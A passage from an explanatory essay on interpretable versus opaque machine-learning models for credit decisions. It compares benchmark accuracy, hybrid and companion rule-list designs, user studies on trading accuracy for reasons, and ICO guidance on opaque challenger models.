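In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that making a model smaller almost always reduces its accuracy, but deny that making it interpretable does. These claims are compatible only because the survey doesn't equate "interpretable" with "small", and *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on how simple the lender needs its model to be.

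Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measured the accuracy and size of models. The table gives averages across 24 real datasets on topics such as credit risk, health and marketing. LightGBM and XGBoost are opaque boosted-tree models. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model with extra terms for some pairs of features. RuleFit and IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, combine short rules or patterns in a linear model.

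| Model | Readable? | AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | No | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Yes | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Yes | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML (two versions) | Yes | 0.9002 and 0.8980 | 140 and 134 |

Suppose the lender takes 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who repaid and one who defaulted. At these averages, LightGBM would rank about 909 pairs correctly, the EBM 908 and RuleFit 900. The EBM's loss is tiny, and much smaller than the gap of 0.017 that Selbæk and Hammer found for a plain additive model, which had no terms for interactions between two features.

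But the EBM has 2,278 parts. These are entries in lookup tables, so they aren't equivalent to LightGBM's parts, which are leaves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces such models learn for pairs of features are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike replaces them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six benchmarks, and close to models with unrestricted pairs.

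This matters more to an auditor than to an applicant. An applicant challenging a refusal needs only the entries that apply to her, so with 20 features and ten pairs she would read 30 numbers, most of them probably small. A lender that wants its staff to understand the entire model would have to accept something like RuleFit's loss. Even RuleFit's rules are less simple than their number suggests, since each typically contains three or four conditions by Krishnamoorthy's estimate.

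The lender can't tell from an average over 24 datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own data. On three small medical datasets, with between 155 and 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat all the other models by 0.005 to 0.010. *XNNTab* (2025) reports much larger gaps in the other direction, using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. An ordinary decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932, so most of that gap came from using a linear model rather than from requiring a readable one.

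There is no reliable way to know in advance which readable method will suit a lender's data best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven such methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. Knowing a dataset's size, balance and similar properties didn't help much in predicting which would do best. A lender should therefore try several before concluding that readable models don't work. Billa and colleagues warn that methods which search for very sparse models take much longer to train, but the computing costs a lender little. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, tuning took about two minutes on average for RuleFit and eight seconds for LightGBM. Finding analysts who know both the business and how to build such models is likely to be the greater expense, and it is one that Rudin concedes.

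Boosted trees may no longer be the right benchmark for readable models. Foundation models for tables, which are trained on other datasets, can make predictions on a new one without further training. *TabFM* (2026) reports that, across 51 datasets, one of these models won most of its head-to-head comparisons with each of the other methods, including carefully tuned boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) also places foundation models at the top of its ranking of 99 methods. A model can win often by small margins, but the comparison with LightGBM probably understates what a lender now gives up by choosing a readable model.

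### When the inputs aren't readable

Rudin's case is weakest for images, sound and free text, because a single pixel or word usually means little. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage here, but they think the networks can be made interpretable. One design classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so they show how it actually reached that answer. Rudin says these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on.

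A person could challenge such a decision by arguing that two image parts aren't really alike. Most explanations of images offer less to challenge, but a list of reasons would offer much more, because here the person can't see why the network rated the parts as similar.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues, in reply to Rudin, that simple models can't adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This is persuasive for a scan that a radiologist can check afterwards, but less so for a loan. A patient shares the doctor's interest in an accurate diagnosis, whereas the accuracy of a lender's model mainly benefits the lender, and an applicant who is wrongly refused is harmed by being unable to contest the decision.

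A readable model that makes more mistakes can still leave fewer people wrongly refused if people can correct more of them. Suppose it wrongly refuses 850 people and the opaque model 800. If 12% of the 800 appeal and win, 704 errors remain. To match that with the readable model, the lender would have to correct 146 of the 850 errors, or about 17%. That seems achievable if people receive the real reasons, but none of these comparisons tested whether real reasons lead to more successful appeals. The target is also higher if the opaque model comes with a good system of flags. With the better reviewers in the earlier example, 510 wrong decisions remained, so the lender would have to correct 40% of the readable model's errors to match that.

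### Dividing the cases between two models

The lender can use different models for different cases. Wang's hybrid rule sets, which Rafique and colleagues describe, first check each applicant against a list of approval rules. If she meets any of them, the lender approves her. If she meets none of them but meets a refusal rule, the lender refuses her. The black box decides all other cases.

Rafique and colleagues' own method uses linear scores instead of rules. For a lender, there would be one score $r(x)$ for repayment and another $d(x)$ for default, and a linear score would have to win by a set margin to take the case:

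$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } r(x) - d(x) \geq \theta_1, \\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } d(x) - r(x) \geq \theta_2, \\ \text{black box decides} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training sets the scores and the margins together, and the designers control how strongly it favours small margins. The smaller the margins, the more cases the linear scores decide. Rafique and colleagues call the share of cases decided by these scores "transparency".

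On Indian survey data about young children's illnesses, a random forest alone was right 66.0% of the time. When linear scores decided 77.7% of the cases and the forest decided the rest, accuracy was 66.4%, so the more readable scores could decide most cases without lowering accuracy. When the linear scores decided every case, however, accuracy fell sharply on all four datasets tested.

In both designs, training determines which model handles each case. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) leaves that choice to the user.

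### Companion Rule Lists

A Companion Rule List is a rule list with a choice attached to each rule. A lender's might begin like this:

1. If the applicant has no missed payments and uses less than 20% of her credit, approve her or ask the black box.
2. Otherwise, if she has missed two payments this year, refuse her or ask the black box.
3. Otherwise, if she has had the same job for five years, approve her or ask the black box.

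The training procedure is designed to put the more accurate rules first, so a lender that wants to make more of its decisions with readable rules has to go further down the list and accept larger losses in accuracy. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a list for assessing customers' credit. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| Rules in use | Decided by a rule | Accuracy lost | Extra errors per 10,000 people |
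|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 40% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Two | 70% | 0.3% | 30 |
| All | 100% | 2.8% | 280 |

The first two rules give 7,000 people a readable decision and add 30 errors. Extending readable decisions to the other 3,000 people adds another 250 errors, or one for every 12 of them. Most lenders would presumably stop at two rules.

Plotting accuracy against transparency gives a curve, and Pan and colleagues judge a list by the area under it. If $T_m$ is the share of people whom the first $m$ rules cover, and $A_m$ is overall accuracy when the lender uses those rules and leaves everyone else to the black box, the area is

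$$\text{AUTAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(A_m + A_{m-1}\right)\left(T_m - T_{m-1}\right).$$

If the black box in the example were 80% accurate, the area would be about 0.794, compared with 0.80 if using the rules didn't reduce accuracy. The area is the average accuracy across all levels of transparency. Pan and colleagues use it because they don't know which level a user will want. A lender that has already chosen 70% transparency should compare lists at that level.

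To build a list, their algorithm starts with three rules and repeatedly adds, removes, reorders or replaces one at random. It usually keeps a change only if the area improves by enough to justify the list's length. They compared the results with CORELS and SBRL, two methods that build a rule list without taking the black box into account. With a random forest as the black box, the areas were:

| Dataset | Companion Rule List | CORELS | SBRL |
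|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 0.688 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| German credit | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.742 |
| Census income | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.847 |
| Juvenile delinquency | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.884 |
| Police stops | 0.688 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| Reoffending | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Telescope data | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
| Shopping coupons | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.742 |

The companion lists did best on seven of the eight datasets, but never beat the better rival by more than 0.011. Their lead on the German credit data was 0.007, which is less than the variation in results between different splits of the data. Which method is used seems to matter less than whether a rule list is combined with a black box at all.

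The first rule in one of the lists predicts that a child will not commit an offence if the child's friends have never broken into a car or building to steal and somebody has attacked the child with a weapon. According to the paper, this rule covers 83.7% of the children. So many children are unlikely to have been attacked, so somebody probably reversed the answers to that question, in the data or in the printed rule. Anyone who reads the rule can notice this mistake, but could easily miss it in a random forest.

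### Would people give up accuracy for a reason?

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box, and excluded ten who failed attention checks. Each person answered 12 questions about income, credit or reoffending. They saw the rule and the estimated accuracy of both models, but no reason for the black box's prediction.

About 80% of participants chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box in relative terms (for example, 67.2% against 70%). When the loss reached 5%, about another fifth switched to the black box. At least 30% preferred the rule even at a loss of 25%. Pan and colleagues conclude that each user should make the choice because people differ so much.

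The participants were mostly computer science and business students playing the part of a decision-maker, such as a judge. None was the person being judged, who might value a reason more, or might only want the model that gives the better answer. The rules also weren't always good reasons. In one sample question, the rule was easy to read but would be hard to defend in an appeal. It predicted that a person wouldn't reoffend because he had more than one probation officer and the record didn't show how long he had waited for a hearing.

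Letting the user choose is also riskier when the decision is about somebody else. If a rule would approve an applicant and the black box would refuse her, her loan depends on which one the underwriter prefers, and an identical applicant may get a different answer. A lender that uses a companion list should set the same stopping point for everyone and record it.

All three designs tend to leave the difficult cases to the black box. Linear scores decide the clear winners, and the most accurate rules are applied first. This makes sense for accuracy, but people with borderline cases are the most likely to want to challenge the decision, and they get no readable reason. A lender could claim that 70% of its decisions are transparent while most of its refusals came from the other 30%, so it should report transparency for refusals separately.

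The lender could also let the black box approve people but never refuse them. The lender would automatically refuse an applicant only under a written rule. If the black box did not approve her and no rule applied, a reviewer would decide. None of the work described here has tested this arrangement, and it would need more reviewers, but everyone refused by a model could challenge the actual reason.

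### An opaque challenger

The ICO found that some banks and insurers run opaque challenger models but let the readable model make every decision. Both models learn from the same data, so a bank can see how much accuracy it gives up by using the readable one. It can also use the challenger to choose or combine the readable model's inputs.

That second use can work well. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to find important feature combinations and added four of them to an EBM. On a collection of regression datasets, the EBM ranked above XGBoost, although some opaque models still did better. The lender gets some of the opaque model's benefit, and the model that makes the decision remains readable. The ICO asks organisations to justify any combined feature and record what it is supposed to represent about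 a person.

Under the ICO's guidance, an organisation that runs a challenger on people's data should always record and document it, even if it uses the results only as a benchmark. If what it learns from the challenger enters "any dimension of actual decision-making", it should treat the challenger as a core production model and explain it to the same standard. The ICO's example of such use is sharing the benchmark results with the staff who make the decisions.

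So a model is part of the decision if its output reaches somebody who decides, regardless of which model formally makes the final decision. A reviewer who sees that a second model scored our applicant at 0.77 has used that model, even if she then upholds the refusal. The lender should therefore be able to explain the 0.77 as well as the 0.62. This is easy if the second model is an independent explainable model. If it is a surrogate, the lender should also be able to say how closely it follows the primary model for people like the applicant.

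The rule is more awkward if the lender wants an opaque challenger to raise flags. Suppose the readable model refuses someone with a score of 0.66 and the challenger gives him 0.78. The disagreement might come from a combination of facts that the readable model can't represent, which would be worth a reviewer's time. But once the reviewer sees the 0.78, the lender has to explain it, and would probably need a surrogate of the challenger to do so. The applicant is still better off than before, because the reason for his refusal is real and only the reason for the flag is an approximation.

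### Which arrangement suits which decision?

Our lender should start with one readable model, because its inputs are facts that people recognise and the evidence suggests that little accuracy would be lost. The ICO advises organisations to prefer interpretable models when they use social or demographic data, and says that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely dictate the use of such models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with something like a linear model, moving to an additive one, and measuring how much predictions improve at each step. The lender can stop when the improvement no longer justifies making the model harder for applicants to understand. A benefits agency has even less reason to use an opaque model, because the conditions it checks are already in the legislation.

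Rudin proposes two rules that would push operators toward letting a readable model make the decision. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require operators to report how accurate their readable alternatives were. The ban would lead to disputes over whether a difference of 0.001 in AUC counts as equal, and an operator could avoid finding a good readable model by putting little effort into the search. An operator could do the same under the reporting rule, but the weak result would be public, and a competitor or consumer group could try to beat it.

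A shared arrangement makes sense if the operator has tested good readable models and found that they still lose too much accuracy, with the loss concentrated in a minority of cases, as in the credit example above. The operator also needs to check whose cases the opaque model decides, and give those people a reviewer with enough time to consider their evidence.

An opaque primary model with a surrogate is the better choice when the opaque model is much more accurate than an explainable one and the extra accuracy benefits the people it is used to make decisions about, as it may with medical scans. This arrangement can also be the only choice for an operator that rents its model from a vendor and has no outcome data to train its own. A lender that already has an opaque model can run a surrogate now, while it spends a year building and testing a replacement.

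The decision is harder when an employer uses a language model to read cover letters. If a readable model decided only on facts extracted from the letters, tone and spelling would no longer count, and the employer's predictions might become less accurate. But the employer should ask whether it would be willing to tell a candidate that it rejected her for her tone.
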